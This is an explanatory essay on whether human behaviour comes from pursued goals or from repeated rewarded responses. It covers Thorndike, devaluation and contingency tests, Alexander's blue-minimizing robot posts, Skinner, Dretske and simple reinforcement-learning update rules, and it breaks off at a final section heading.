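# Do people pursue goals or repeat what was rewarded?

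## Two explanations of why people act

Philosophers and psychologists explain human action in two main ways. In the first, a person acts because she wants an outcome and believes the action will bring it about. In the second, she acts because the same action was rewarded in similar circumstances before, which made her more likely to repeat it. In daily life, almost everyone explains people's actions by their goals. Explanation by past rewards grew out of laboratory work on how animals learn, and its boldest defenders want it to replace talk of goals altogether.

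When a woman walks to the same café every morning and buys a coffee, the everyday explanation is that she wants coffee and believes the café sells it. In a similar example from Lockery and Stich, Fred got up and walked into the kitchen because he wanted a drink and believed he could get one there. If he had believed there was nothing to drink in the kitchen, he would have stayed in the living room or looked elsewhere. The explanation therefore also implies what he would have done with a different belief or desire.

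Her history gives another explanation of the same walk. Some months ago she tried the café, perhaps by chance, and the coffee was good. She walked there and got coffee again the next day and the day after, and each time the link between her morning situation (the front door, the hour, the corner of the street) and the walk grew a little stronger. By now the situation is enough to start her walking, and she doesn't need to think of coffee on the way. Coffee matters in both explanations, but according to the lecture *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a habitual action is related to its outcome through their shared past, while a goal-directed action is related to it through a present intention that specifies the outcome.

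### The basic terms

A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and selects actions to bring about. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, quotes a similar definition from the psychologists Austin and Vancouver, who describe goals as "internal representations of desired states". Requiring that the outcome be represented keeps the definition from covering too much. A river ends in the sea, but the sea is not its goal because nothing in the river represents the sea.

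A reward is an event, such as getting food, money or praise, that follows an action and can make it more likely later. Reinforcement is the strengthening of an action by the reward that followed it. Goals and rewards don't always occur together. If a woman walks to a coffee machine and the coffee she gets makes later walks more likely, the coffee is a reward, even if she never aimed at it. If the machine is broken one morning, coffee may still be her goal, although she gets no reward.

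The law of effect, the classic statement of how reinforcement works, comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who watched cats learn to escape from boxes. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, held that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, the ones closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. He defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. On Hearst's reading, the effect of a response only strengthens or weakens the connection. An animal whose response is rewarded comes, loosely speaking, to feel like making that response, without coming to expect anything. Thorndike also rejected the idea that needing a certain behaviour helps to create it. He thought that a difficulty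 acts only as a stimulus, and that its relief only strengthens whichever response happened to end it.

A habit is a response that a learned cue triggers, regardless of how much the person now values the outcome. A goal-directed action depends on how much the person now values the outcome and on their belief that the action will produce it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose definition the lecture quotes, adds that the belief and the value must combine "in a way that rationalizes the action". For example, walking to a café makes sense if you both want coffee and believe the café sells it.

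This use of "habit" is narrower than the everyday one. Her neighbours would call the morning walk a habit because she does it every day. But if she would give up the walk as soon as she stopped liking coffee, it is a goal-directed action that she performs often.

### Three claims that need separating

People who doubt that goals explain behaviour tend to make three claims together: that talk of goals is only a shortcut for predicting what people do, that past reward is what produces behaviour, and that people do not search for the action that would bring the most reward. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can be true while another is false.

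Describing behaviour in terms of goals can be a mere shortcut even when reward plays no part. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, point out that even a sunflower's turning towards light invites explanation by beliefs and desires. "It wants the sun" predicts the flower's movement quite well, yet the flower has no wants and was never rewarded for turning. People can also repeat an act that no reward ever followed, such as touching the gatepost on the way out of the house. Thorndike allowed for this by adding to his law of effect a law of exercise, which holds that repetition alone strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. He thought that an indifferent response made often could become more closely connected with a situation than a more satisfying one made rarely. He claimed that the two laws together, rather than reward alone, explain all learning.

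Past reward can also shape behaviour through people's goals. The earlier coffees may have taught the woman that this café makes good coffee and given her a taste for it. If she now walks there because she wants that coffee and knows the café makes it, she is literally pursuing a goal, and past reward explains why she has that goal.

A person can have a goal without looking for the most rewarding option. A woman may settle on the first decent café she finds and never compare it with another. A person can also plan carefully for something other than reward. Someone who writes a will so that her niece inherits the house has chosen an action for its outcome, though she will be dead when that outcome arrives. Someone who thinks reward explains action may reply that signing the will brought relief, or that the family praised her for it. That may be true, but relief at signing is a different event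 from the niece's inheritance, and the reply works only if relief produced the signing. If whatever a person plans for counts as a reward, "people seek reward" is true of any plan by definition.

In other cases, people search for the best option because searching was rewarded before. A shopper may compare prices because doing so has saved her money. Reinforcement explains why she compares them, and she is searching for the best deal when she does.

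### Four candidate mechanisms

"Past reward" and "habit" can each refer to more than one process. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, contrast the traditional view of a habit, in which a stimulus triggers the behaviour directly, with recent computational models in which the agent selects among actions by the future value it expects from each. These models rely on cached-value (model-free) learning, in which the agent stores a running estimate of the reward each action has brought and chooses by those estimates. In planning (model-based control), the agent instead chooses by predicting what each action would lead to and what that outcome is worth now. *Motivational control of habits* describes the difference as that between retrieving a value from memory and consulting an internal model that relates actions to future states of the world.

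Direct triggering of a habit can develop in two ways. In a value-free habit, performing the action strengthens the tendency to repeat it, whether or not a reward follows. In direct strengthening by reward, the tendency grows only when a reward follows, as in the law of effect. The table applies all four mechanisms to the café.

| Mechanism | What earlier mornings leave behind | What produces today's walk | First morning after she goes off coffee |
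|---|---|---|---|
| Value-free habit | A tie between cue and walk that grows with every walk | The cue | She walks |
| Direct strengthening by reward | A tie between cue and walk that grows when coffee follows | The cue | She walks |
| Cached-value learning | A running estimate of the reward the walk has brought | The highest estimate among her options | She walks |
| Planning | Knowledge of what each option leads to | A prediction of coffee and its worth to her now | She stays away, unless she wants something else there |

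Cached-value learning is hard to classify as either habit or planning. A person who chose this way would compare her options and take the one with the highest stored value, so in a thin sense she would prefer the most rewarding action. But that value records only how much reward the action brought in the past, not what the reward was, so it cannot change when coffee alone loses its appeal. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes such an agent more generally as choosing by expected long-run value, without considering its current needs or its knowledge of what causes what.

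Direct strengthening has its own difficulty explaining the trip to the café, because the reward is delayed. Thorndike thought a cat would almost certainly never learn to turn a button if the door opened 500 seconds later, and a ten-minute walk takes 600 seconds. So the law of effect, in its plain form, explains the woman's last steps to the counter more easily than her first steps out of the door.

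One person may well have several of these mechanisms. Different ones may produce different acts, or the same act on different days, so in practice the question is which one is at work in a given case.

### Why watching her is not enough

On an ordinary morning, the coffee is good and the café sells it, so all four mechanisms would lead her there. Observing her on a thousand more such mornings wouldn't show which mechanism is at work, because they would all produce the same behavior.

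Heyes and Dickinson argue that behaviour involving no belief or desire will look rational to the extent that natural selection has fitted it to the animal's surroundings. An observer can distinguish it from behaviour that does involve beliefs and desires only where the usual relation between action and consequence no longer holds. Learning creates the same problem within a single life, because reward produces habits that suit the situations in which they were learned.

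The philosopher Bennett (1991) describes a further obstacle in *How to read minds in behavior*. Behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we already know what it believes, and shows what it believes only if we already know what it wants. Suppose the woman keeps walking to the café after it has stopped selling coffee. We can always say that she still wants coffee and hopes the café has started selling it again. To get any further, an experimenter has to change either the desire or the belief, and have independent evidence that the change worked. The two standard tests do this. Outcome devaluation changes how much she wants the coffee, and contingency degradation changes the link between walking and getting it.

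### Outcome devaluation and the extinction test

Outcome devaluation tests whether a person still acts to get a reward she no longer wants. Suppose a woman who makes coffee every morning drinks a cup at a friend's house, falls violently ill, and from then on cannot stand the smell. The test is whether she still makes coffee the next morning.

It matters that she fell ill at the friend's house, because if she had fallen ill at the café, discomfort would have followed the walk and the law of effect would also predict fewer walks. Here, the link between the cue and the walk is as strong as it was the day before, and any stored estimate of the walk's value is unchanged. If she stays at home, something in her must connect the walk with coffee in particular, and coffee with its current value. If she sets out as usual, her walk that morning did not depend on wanting coffee.

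*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a laboratory version of this question. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, the experimenter feeds it pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Alternatively, the experimenter can let the rat eat its fill of pellets just before the test. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts the presses.

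During this count the lever delivers nothing. This is called an extinction test, and it ensures that the rat's behaviour can reflect only what it learned before. If pellets still arrived, the rat would press, get a pellet it now dislikes, and have a new reason to press less. The decline would then show only that bad consequences weaken responses, which is already part of the law of effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that withholding the reinforcer during the test prevents new reinforcement learning. In the café example, the evidence is likewise what the woman does before she has a drink there that turns her stomach, because her absence the day after tells us little.

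Rats gradually press less when pressing earns no pellets, even if they still like them. The design Bouton describes therefore includes a comparison group that receives the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so it has no reason to dislike the food. Both groups then press a lever that delivers no pellets. If the rats that learned to dislike the pellets press less than the comparison group, the lack of pellets cannot be the cause, because it is the same for both.

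### Contingency degradation

In contingency degradation, she still loves coffee, but the café stops selling it. Suppose a friend messages her the news the evening before her usual walk there. If she plans, she will change her route. If a cue triggers the walk directly, or if she relies on a stored estimate of the walk's value, she will still go the next morning, because the message changes neither the cue's effect nor the estimate.

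The contingency between an action and an outcome has a simple measure, the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If the café supplies coffee on nine out of ten mornings when she goes, and she gets none when she stays away, ΔP is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. If the café stops selling coffee, ΔP falls to zero. It would also fall to zero if the café kept selling coffee but her office began to hand out free coffee on nine mornings in ten. Laboratories usually lower ΔP in this second way. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical experiment, in which the animal gets the same reward whether or not it presses the lever.

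Some versions reverse the link. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people to press a key when a shape appeared on a screen. During training, pressing brought coins with a probability of 0.6 and not pressing brought none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing now brought them with a probability of 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3 and people who kept pressing earned less than those who stopped.

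This test is harder to keep free of new learning than devaluation. A rat cannot read a message, so it has to learn the new arrangement through experience. Molinero and colleagues did not warn their participants when the change would come either, and coins kept arriving throughout the test. Under those conditions, a cached-value learner would also come to hold back, as its estimate for waiting rose above its estimate for pressing. A person who adapts in such a test is not responding rigidly to a cue, but she may or may not be planning. A change in her behavior is stronger evidence of planning if it comes as soon as she has the information, before she has experienced any consequences of the new arrangement.

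### What counts as failing the test

If a woman keeps walking to the café after she stops liking coffee, she may be acting from habit, but she may also like the barista, the croissants or twenty minutes out of the house. Heyes and Dickinson accept this limit on their method. When behaviour doesn't change, either it did not rest on a belief and a desire, or the experimenter manipulated the wrong thing.

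This problem is serious in experiments with people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) discuss studies in which participants eat one snack until they are full and then press keys that earn more of it. Some may keep pressing because they plan to eat the food later, want to do well in the experiment, or are bored. Others may never have been properly full. All of these participants appear in the data to be acting from habit, even though they are pursuing a goal. The researchers therefore want to check how much each participant still likes the food, since a group's average liking can drop even when some individuals like it as much as before.

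In Bouton's account, a rat acting out of habit keeps pressing the lever for a pellet it would refuse if offered. The equivalent is a woman who walks to the café and reaches the counter, though she does not want the coffee and has no other reason to be there.

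## The argument that goals are a shortcut for prediction

In 2011 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, argued that people do not have goals in the way they suppose. He claimed that people carry out learned responses, which everyone, including the person acting, describes as pursuing goals because the description is convenient. He made this argument in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*, sixteen posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. The posts begin with an imaginary machine, then discuss how we predict other people and, finally, how we understand ourselves.

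### A robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and measures the colours in the image. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at that part of the scene and moves on. An onlooker would say it wants to destroy everything blue, and might guess someone built it to kill cancer cells stained with blue dye, or to fight an enemy in blue uniforms.

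Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector throws a blue hologram into the air. Every time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, though the laser passes through the image and changes nothing. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. Next he fits a lens over the camera that swaps the colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot starts shooting yellow things. It doesn't resist the person fitting the lens or correct for the lens afterwards.

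The hologram works much like contingency degradation, in that firing no longer removes any blue but the robot goes on firing. Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human intelligence, which can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. Even when the module learns exactly how a hologram projector works, the robot still shoots at the hologram. The robot never had a mission against blue. If the module inferred one from the robot's behaviour, as the onlooker did, it would be ashamed to find itself shooting yellow things.

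Alexander compares amending the robot's goal, for example to minimising whatever registers as blue in its current visual system except holograms, to overfitting a curve. Each failure adds a term, and the result explains nothing beyond the data. If anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the people who built the robot. Alexander calls the robot a behavior-executor, a system that runs fixed responses and doesn't steer towards any outcome.

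A reader, Wei Dai, replied with a second robot that does have a goal. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers a world without blue cells. In the hologram room it would also shoot at the hologram, because its model of the world doesn't include projectors. So a futile shot doesn't prove that a machine lacks a goal, since it may have a goal and a poor model. A better test is whether the machine acts differently once it has better information. Alexander's robot fails that test, but only because he stipulated that nothing the module learns can affect the laser. Only evidence about people can show whether their knowledge is similarly cut off from their actions.

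### Game programs and presidents

In a later post Alexander asks why anyone would mistake such a machine for a goal-seeker. Neither evolution nor the heart wants anything, but people say that evolution wanted porcupines to be safe from predators, or that the heart speeds up during exercise because it wants to send the body more blood. The description of the heart is useful because few doctors can remember every reflex that controls it, and someone who assumes that it will do whatever pumps blood effectively will rarely be far wrong.

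His main example is the computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization IV. Even with the source code, he could not work out its next move by hand in a reasonable time, but he predicts it well by assuming that it wants to win. He expects it to attack if he leaves a border city undefended, and to build pikemen if he builds an army of mounted units. He treats Barack Obama, then president, the same way. Nobody could calculate Obama's next speech from the state of his neurons, but anyone could predict that he would not drop a nuclear bomb on Toronto, because doing so would defeat all his apparent goals.

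Alexander is right that predictions from goals can succeed where there is no goal. This refutes the common defence that talk of goals must be true because it works, but it doesn't show which successful predictions are made where there is no goal. The game program is a weak example, because he had never seen its code and only imagined what was in it. Some game programs do predict where each possible move would lead and choose by the result, and saying that such a program is trying to win describes its mechanism fairly well. Alexander allows for this in *Secrets of the eliminati*, another post in the series, where he writes that a program built to maximise some measure of value does have goals and that a close look would find them in its code.

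### Turning the shortcut on ourselves

*The limits of introspection*, also by Alexander, claims that the goals we find in ourselves come from "the same machinery that infers goals and preferences in others". On this view we are like the robot's side module, watching what we do and guessing at a reason. His evidence is a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson of experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In one, customers favoured the right-hand garment in a row but said they chose it for its fabric. They were wrong about why they chose that garment, but they may still have been right that they were trying to pick the best one.

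*Secrets of the eliminati* applies the idea to ordinary preferences. If Alexander eats dinner at six every day, he can say that he prefers to eat at six, but he thinks this only summarises his behaviour and doesn't explain it. He treats the fear of death the same way. People run from burning buildings, yet hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. He argues that if a single dislike of death controlled both choices, people who flee fires should also sign up for cryonics. He thinks it more accurate to say that a fire triggers fleeing, while the thought of dying in old age doesn't trigger signing up for cryonics.

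Both examples leave out what the person believes. One reader asked about someone who eats at six because she sleeps better when she does. Suppose she would move dinner to eight if she learned that she slept better after eating late. Then her concern for sleep explains each early dinner, and she could have had that concern before the first one. Similarly, a man who wants to live will take the stairs out of a fire but ignore cryonics if he believes that only the stairs would save him. His choices look inconsistent only to an observer who assumes he thinks both would save him, which is the difficulty Bennett described.

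### The cookie and the would-be astronaut

Alexander separates urges that a person would rather not have, which psychiatrists call ego-dystonic, from aims that the person endorses, which they call ego-syntonic. For the first, he imagines himself on a diet with a cookie in front of him, and for the second, a boy called Timmy who hopes to become an astronaut. He then asks what the dieter and Timmy would each do in the following situations.

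| Situation | The urge to eat the cookie | The aim of becoming an astronaut |
|---|---|---|
| A button brings about the outcome | With no cookie in sight, Alexander has no urge to press a button that would teleport one into his stomach | Timmy presses it |
| A button removes the desire | Alexander presses it without hesitation | Timmy avoids it, because he would then never become an astronaut |
| A distraction makes him miss his chance | Alexander isn't upset when he remembers the cookie | Timmy is angry that he missed the applications |

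Alexander concludes that the urge is only a tendency, because it disappears when the setting changes. Timmy's aim persists through the same changes, and Alexander grants that consciously endorsed goals behave "to some degree" as genuine preferences. But he immediately adds that such goals have little effect on daily life. Someone may believe that helping others matters most and still give much less than half her income to charity.

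These are imagined reactions, so they are evidence mainly of what Alexander expects people to do. The first test is also an unfair test of the desire for a cookie, because someone who wants to taste a cookie has no reason to have one sent straight to his stomach. The second test shows whether a person approves of a desire, not whether the desire guides his actions. A smoker who would gladly press a button to be rid of his craving may still check his phone for open shops at midnight and drive across town to one. His craving fails Alexander's test for a preference, but his driving depends on what he wants and where he believes he can get it, so it is goal-directed. An aim can also pass all three tests and produce very little action, like the generous person's concern for charity.

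### The patient who stops smoking

Alexander (2011) needs reinforcement to explain actions that people take without having tried them before. *Basics of Human Reinforcement* begins with the example of insulting a frightening-looking man in a bar. Most people would never do this, though most have never been beaten up for it. Alexander suggests that the lesson may generalise from similar experiences. The behaviourist John Watson repeatedly paired a white rat with a loud noise until an infant known as Little Albert came to fear the rat. Albert then also feared a brown rabbit and a white Santa Claus beard. People also learn by watching what happens to others. Some rewards may be internal, such as feeling good about oneself after an act.

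Alexander then admits that this is still not enough. A patient who enjoys smoking and has never suffered from it quits when a doctor tells him it will cause cancer. The patient may have had no earlier experience similar enough to generalise from, and may never have seen anyone else suffer from smoking. Alexander adds that calling the cause internal reinforcement doesn't solve the problem, because we would then have to explain how a sentence from a doctor made smoking feel bad.

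One answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Alexander quotes. Dennett proposed an "inner environment, in which tryouts can be safely executed", so that a person can reject an action without performing it. For the tryouts to be useful, the inner environment has to contain a good deal of information about the outer one. Alexander cites some support from brain scans. People who had stayed out of a simulated market while it rose showed a signal much like the one they might have had if they had invested and won. But he finds the proposal too magical. He knows that heroin is very enjoyable, yet he can't become addicted by thinking about it. He also objects that most patients ignore their doctor's advice to quit an unhealthy habit, though people often quit after their first heart attack.

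The heroin objection conflates craving with planning. A person who imagines the pleasure of heroin can also imagine what it would do to his life, and if he chose by predicted consequences, he would avoid it. The second objection, which is stronger, suggests that established habits and cravings often override foresight, but not that they always do. One reader of the post pointed to smoking bans, where smokers go without cigarettes for long periods because they fear a modest fine, even though they have never paid one. Apparently, a warning can be enough when the penalty is easy to picture.

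Alexander's guess, which he calls wild, is that the doctor's words create a weak link between smoking and cancer "through cognition alone", and that some motivation then travels along it. This is close to the kind of explanation he set out to avoid, because the patient stops on account of what he believes smoking will lead to and how much he wants to avoid it. Alexander also notes that theories of reinforcement learning rely on expected reward, and that many of the ways people compute it remain vague. If people sometimes compute it by predicting the results of an action, then the theory includes planning for those actions.

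### Skinner, Dennett and Churchland

Alexander presents behaviourism as one of the first theories to treat people as behavior-executors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the work of the psychologist B. F. Skinner as the fullest and most influential expression of behaviourism in psychology. Skinner used the law of effect to replace explanations that appeal to the future. In a passage from *Science and Human Behavior*, republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2016), he wrote that we should say a man acts because of "the consequences which have followed similar behavior in the past". In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, excerpted by the Foundation (2021), he complained that almost everyone still explains human behaviour by aims and goals, a practice he thought physics and biology were right to abandon.

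Skinner modelled his account of behaviour on natural selection. Mutations arise, and their consequences determine which of them spread. In the same way, new behaviour appears, and its consequences determine whether it recurs. Both bodies and actions can therefore look designed although nothing aimed at the result. Skinner's *Selection by consequences* adds culture as a further kind of selection and treats human behaviour as the joint product of all three. Skinner (1974), in *About Behaviorism*, lists the claim that behaviourism "has no place for intention or purpose" among the common mistakes about it. He kept the word "purpose" but held that an action's purpose lies in the history that made it likely.

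Skinner also disagreed with Alexander about whether goals are useful. Suppose a host wonders whether a guest will come to dinner. The host doesn't know the guest's whole history, so it seems simpler to assume the guest will come if he wants to. Skinner replied, in a passage the B. F. Skinner Foundation reprints, that we would still have to predict what the guest wants: "The inner explanation is no short cut to the information we need." Alexander has the better case on whether goals are useful in practice.

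If the guest has said he wants to come and he believes the dinner is on Friday, the host can expect him on Friday. If she calls to move it to Saturday, she can expect him on Saturday without learning anything more about his past.

Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Readers of Alexander's series noticed at once that his argument resembles Dennett's. But a person can take this stance towards a guest, a chess program or a sunflower without deciding what is inside it. Alexander also claims that the word "goal" describes nothing inside people.

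That claim brings him closer to eliminative materialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines as the view that some or all of the mental states assumed by common sense do not exist. Paul Churchland defended it in a 1981 article. Rosenberg writes in *How to be an Eliminativist* that the thesis originally rested on the explanatory weakness of theories that attribute content to the brain, and that neuroscience has since strengthened it. Alexander starts from nearly the opposite premise, that goals predict people so well that we can't do without them, so his examples of successful prediction give little support to an argument from explanatory weakness.

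### When a shortcut tracks something real

Several readers of *Secrets of the eliminati* objected that a description can be both convenient and true. One wrote that a picture can contain a red pixel even if no single bit in the image file makes that pixel red and does nothing else. Preferences might likewise be real but spread across the brain. Another reader proposed that a high-level description is real if its predictions often come true, and that anyone who wants to discard it should produce a model that predicts better.

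This standard is too loose, because it would count the heart as having desires. Alexander's robot suggests a stricter one, that the prediction must still hold when circumstances change. Saying that a river "wants to reach the lowest level" predicts its course until the water meets a ridge and collects in a lake high above the sea, though a walker who wanted to reach the sea would climb the ridge. If predictions based on a goal keep succeeding through such changes, and the fixed responses we know of would have failed, the goal does more than summarise past behaviour.

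People can also tell us what they want when circumstances change. One commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* considered this the main difference between people and the robot, because we can ask people what they want instead of guessing from what they do on autopilot. Another replied by imagining a robot that gives thoughtful answers about its values and then goes back to shooting at blue. What a person says she wants is therefore weak evidence of a goal unless it also changes what she does.

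*Urges vs. Goals* (2012), another LessWrong post, gives a first-person example in which a goal seems to produce behaviour that urges alone would not. The car owner in the example has an urge to drive a car that runs smoothly but never an urge to have it serviced, and thinks the servicing would never happen without the goal of a well-maintained car. The post accepts that people are bad at connecting goals to urges, but denies that this makes their ideals fake. A defender of reinforcement could answer that other people's approval rewards the small steps, and the post agrees that much long-term behaviour depends on such approval, including wearing seatbelts and keeping a house clean. The example is therefore only suggestive. To decide the matter, we would need to know whether the owner would stop servicing the car as soon as she learned that it did no good.

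### Denying goals in order to find the truth

Another objection is that Alexander's position undermines itself. One reader argued that if goals are only a convenient fiction, beliefs could equally be one, and seeking the truth requires both. The reader had been trying to find out the truth about the robot, but on this view he would have neither the aim nor the beliefs. When Alexander wrote that eliminativists "want to prove" their view, a commenter on *Secrets of the eliminati* joked that he must have meant they take actions which tend to result in proofs.

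Defenders of eliminative materialism reply that the self-refutation charge assumes the theory in dispute. It presumes that arguing requires goals, while eliminativists hope to explain arguing in some other way. They compare the charge to a believer in vital spirits objecting that anyone who denies them would have to be dead to be right. That objection assumes that living things need a vital spirit. This reply answers the charge of contradiction, but eliminativists must still explain inquiry, in which people look for evidence they have never seen and change their methods when the old ones fail.

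Alexander's own conclusion still allows for goals. *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* describes Bob, who recommends ten years in prison for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Later, after forgetting this, he recommends five years for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. When someone shows him both answers, he decides he was prejudiced and changes them. Alexander thinks a tendency that survives this kind of reflection is about as close to a preference as anyone gets. He says it won't motivate a person automatically, but a person can motivate himself towards it indirectly. Someone who finds ways to make himself act as he thinks best is choosing means to an end.

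### Explanations that cannot fail

In a 1959 review of Skinner's book on language, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that "reinforcement" becomes an empty term when it is stretched to cover everything. A laboratory experimenter can identify the food pellet before the rat presses the lever, but outside the laboratory a theorist can see that someone persists in an activity and conclude that something must be reinforcing it. Alexander's list of rewards includes food, money, status, and moral and aesthetic satisfaction. He defends including internal rewards by saying that all reinforcement is partly internal, since something in an animal must make food, but not rocks, reinforcing.

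That reply is fair, but each new reward needs evidence apart from the behaviour it explains. In one good example Alexander mentions, monkeys give up juice to look at pictures of high-status monkeys and demand extra juice to look at low-status ones, so the amount of juice measures how much they value the pictures. He offers no such evidence when he says that a man keeps thinking "I don't believe in ghosts" because the thought makes him feel intelligent and modern.

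Goals can become just as empty. Take any machine at all, assign a value of 1 to whatever it does next and 0 to everything else, and it maximises value without fail. A more respectable version gives the agent beliefs. For any rule r(s) that assigns a response to each stimulus s, we can find beliefs about some hidden fact x that make the response the best choice:

r(s) = argmax over r of ∫ u(s, r, x) f(x | s) dx

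Here u is the value of the response if x is the case, and f gives the probability of x after the agent has observed s. Some such beliefs always exist, so finding them proves nothing. They are informative when they match the animal's world or predict what the animal will do after that world changes.

Psychologists studying conditioning had to add exceptions to their laws in many cases where animals behaved more sensibly than the laws predicted. A rat that finds cheese down one passage of a maze is often less likely to take that passage next time, contrary to the law of effect. Looking elsewhere makes sense, since the rat has just eaten the cheese there. Rats learn in a single trial to avoid a taste that preceded sickness but are slow to connect a sound with sickness, which is sensible because taste is the better guide to bad food. An animal that received food for only some of its lever presses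 keeps pressing for longer after the food stops than one that was fed every time. This is also reasonable, since the food has stopped before and come back.

These findings are strong evidence against a single simple law of reinforcement. They are weaker evidence that rats reason, because natural selection could have produced the exceptions as fixed rules, such as searching a new place after a meal.

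### Reinforcement as the source of goals

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the two explanations are compatible, because reinforcement gives a representation its role in explaining behaviour. Suppose that a state in a woman's brain registers whether a café's lights are on. At first the state has no effect on where she walks. If she crosses the street when the lights are on, she gets coffee, and if she crosses when they are off, she gets nothing. Reward gradually connects the state to crossing the street because the state indicates that the café is open. From then on, what the state represents helps to explain why she crosses, and her history of reward explains how it came to have that influence.

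If Dretske is right, a person whose action has a history of reinforcement may still have acted on a belief or a desire. Alexander later gave a similar account of evolution. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, he writes that evolution gave him hunger, not the specific behaviour of opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, which he worked out himself.

Even a robot that meets Dretske's conditions may not have a goal. A trainer could reward it for firing its laser whenever its camera registered blue, until the blue signal controlled the laser because of what it indicated. The signal would then represent something and help explain why the robot fired, but the robot would still fire at holograms. To have a goal, it would also need to represent the outcome of firing, and not fire when that outcome was impossible or no longer wanted.

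## How reward can shape behaviour without being sought

In Dretske's account, reward has to change a connection inside the learner. Learning theorists describe such changes with update rules, short formulas for how one experience alters what a learner stores. Each of the four mechanisms in the café example has its own update rule, and these rules show where reward comes in and where it doesn't.

In the formulas below, ← means "becomes". The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience counts. The reward r is 1 when the woman gets a coffee she enjoys and 0 otherwise.

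### Strengthening the act just done

Direct strengthening by reward has a modern version in policy-gradient rules, which engineers use to train neural networks. The simplest of them, called REINFORCE, is

θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of numbers inside the learner that control its behaviour, and π(a | s) is the probability that it performs act a in situation s. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the act just performed more probable. The reward r sets the size of the step.

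For a woman who either walks to the café or stays at home, one number is enough. Let h be her tendency to walk, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) be the probability that she walks. The rule then becomes

after walking: h ← h + α r (1 − p)

after staying at home: h ← h − α r p

She starts with h = 0, so she walks on half of all mornings. If α is 0.1, one walk that ends in good coffee raises h by 0.05 and the probability of walking from 0.5 to about 0.512. Doubling the reward would double the increase in h. When r is 0, h doesn't change, so this plain form of the rule never weakens an act that is no longer rewarded. Practical versions subtract a baseline from r, usually the average reward so far, so a walk that brings less than the baseline lowers h.

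The reward appears only in the formula that changes h. Her choice the next morning depends only on h, which contains no information about coffee. She does not need to be able to detect the reward, because a trainer could record what she did, work out r in another room and adjust h overnight.

### Storing an estimate of the reward

A cached-value learner updates Q, her running estimate for an action, with

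Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward she got and the reward she expected. With α = 0.1, each walk closes a tenth of the gap. Starting from 0, rewarded walks raise Q to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and after n of them it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If the coffee were good on only nine mornings in ten, Q would settle near 0.9. The tendency h keeps rising slowly, without settling, as long as only walking is rewarded.

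*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares choosing by such estimates to looking up values in a table. Choosing this way takes very little computation, but the learner can't adjust to a change in the world until she has acted as before and directly experienced the consequences.

### Repetition without reward

In the value-free habit that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed, reward drops out of the formula. In its simplest form, the strength H of the tie between the morning situation and the walk changes as follows:

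after walking: H ← H + α(1 − H)

after doing something else in that situation: H ← H + α(0 − H)

Over time, H approaches the share of mornings on which she walks. The rule for walking is the cached-value rule with r fixed at 1, however good or bad the coffee was. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used this substitution to model how people learn from feedback, and the model fitted their choices better than one with ordinary cached values.

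A learner with only this rule would repeat bad choices as readily as good ones. Collins simulated such a learner on a task with two options, and it performed at chance no matter how often the better option was rewarded. When Collins added a short-term memory for outcomes, the memory steered enough early choices towards the better option for a habit of choosing it to form. So a value-free habit needs some other process to choose the action initially.

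### Predicting what an action will bring

A planner works out the value V of each action a when she chooses:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) u(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and u(o) is how much she values that outcome now. Σ means that she adds up the products of the two for all the outcomes she considers. If walking leads to coffee with probability 0.9, coffee is worth 1 to her, and no other outcome matters to her, then the walk is worth 0.9.

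She may have learned the probability from her own walks, but she could also have read it on a sign or worked it out from the opening hours. Her liking for coffee may also come from past rewards. Even if she learned both from experience, she isn't a cached-value learner, because she stores the probability and the worth separately, and changing either one changes V immediately.

This flexibility requires a lot of computation. Someone who looks ten steps ahead with three options at each step has 59,049 sequences to consider. A real planner has to ignore most of them, so she may plan badly even when she chooses an action for its outcome.

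### Twenty mornings at the café

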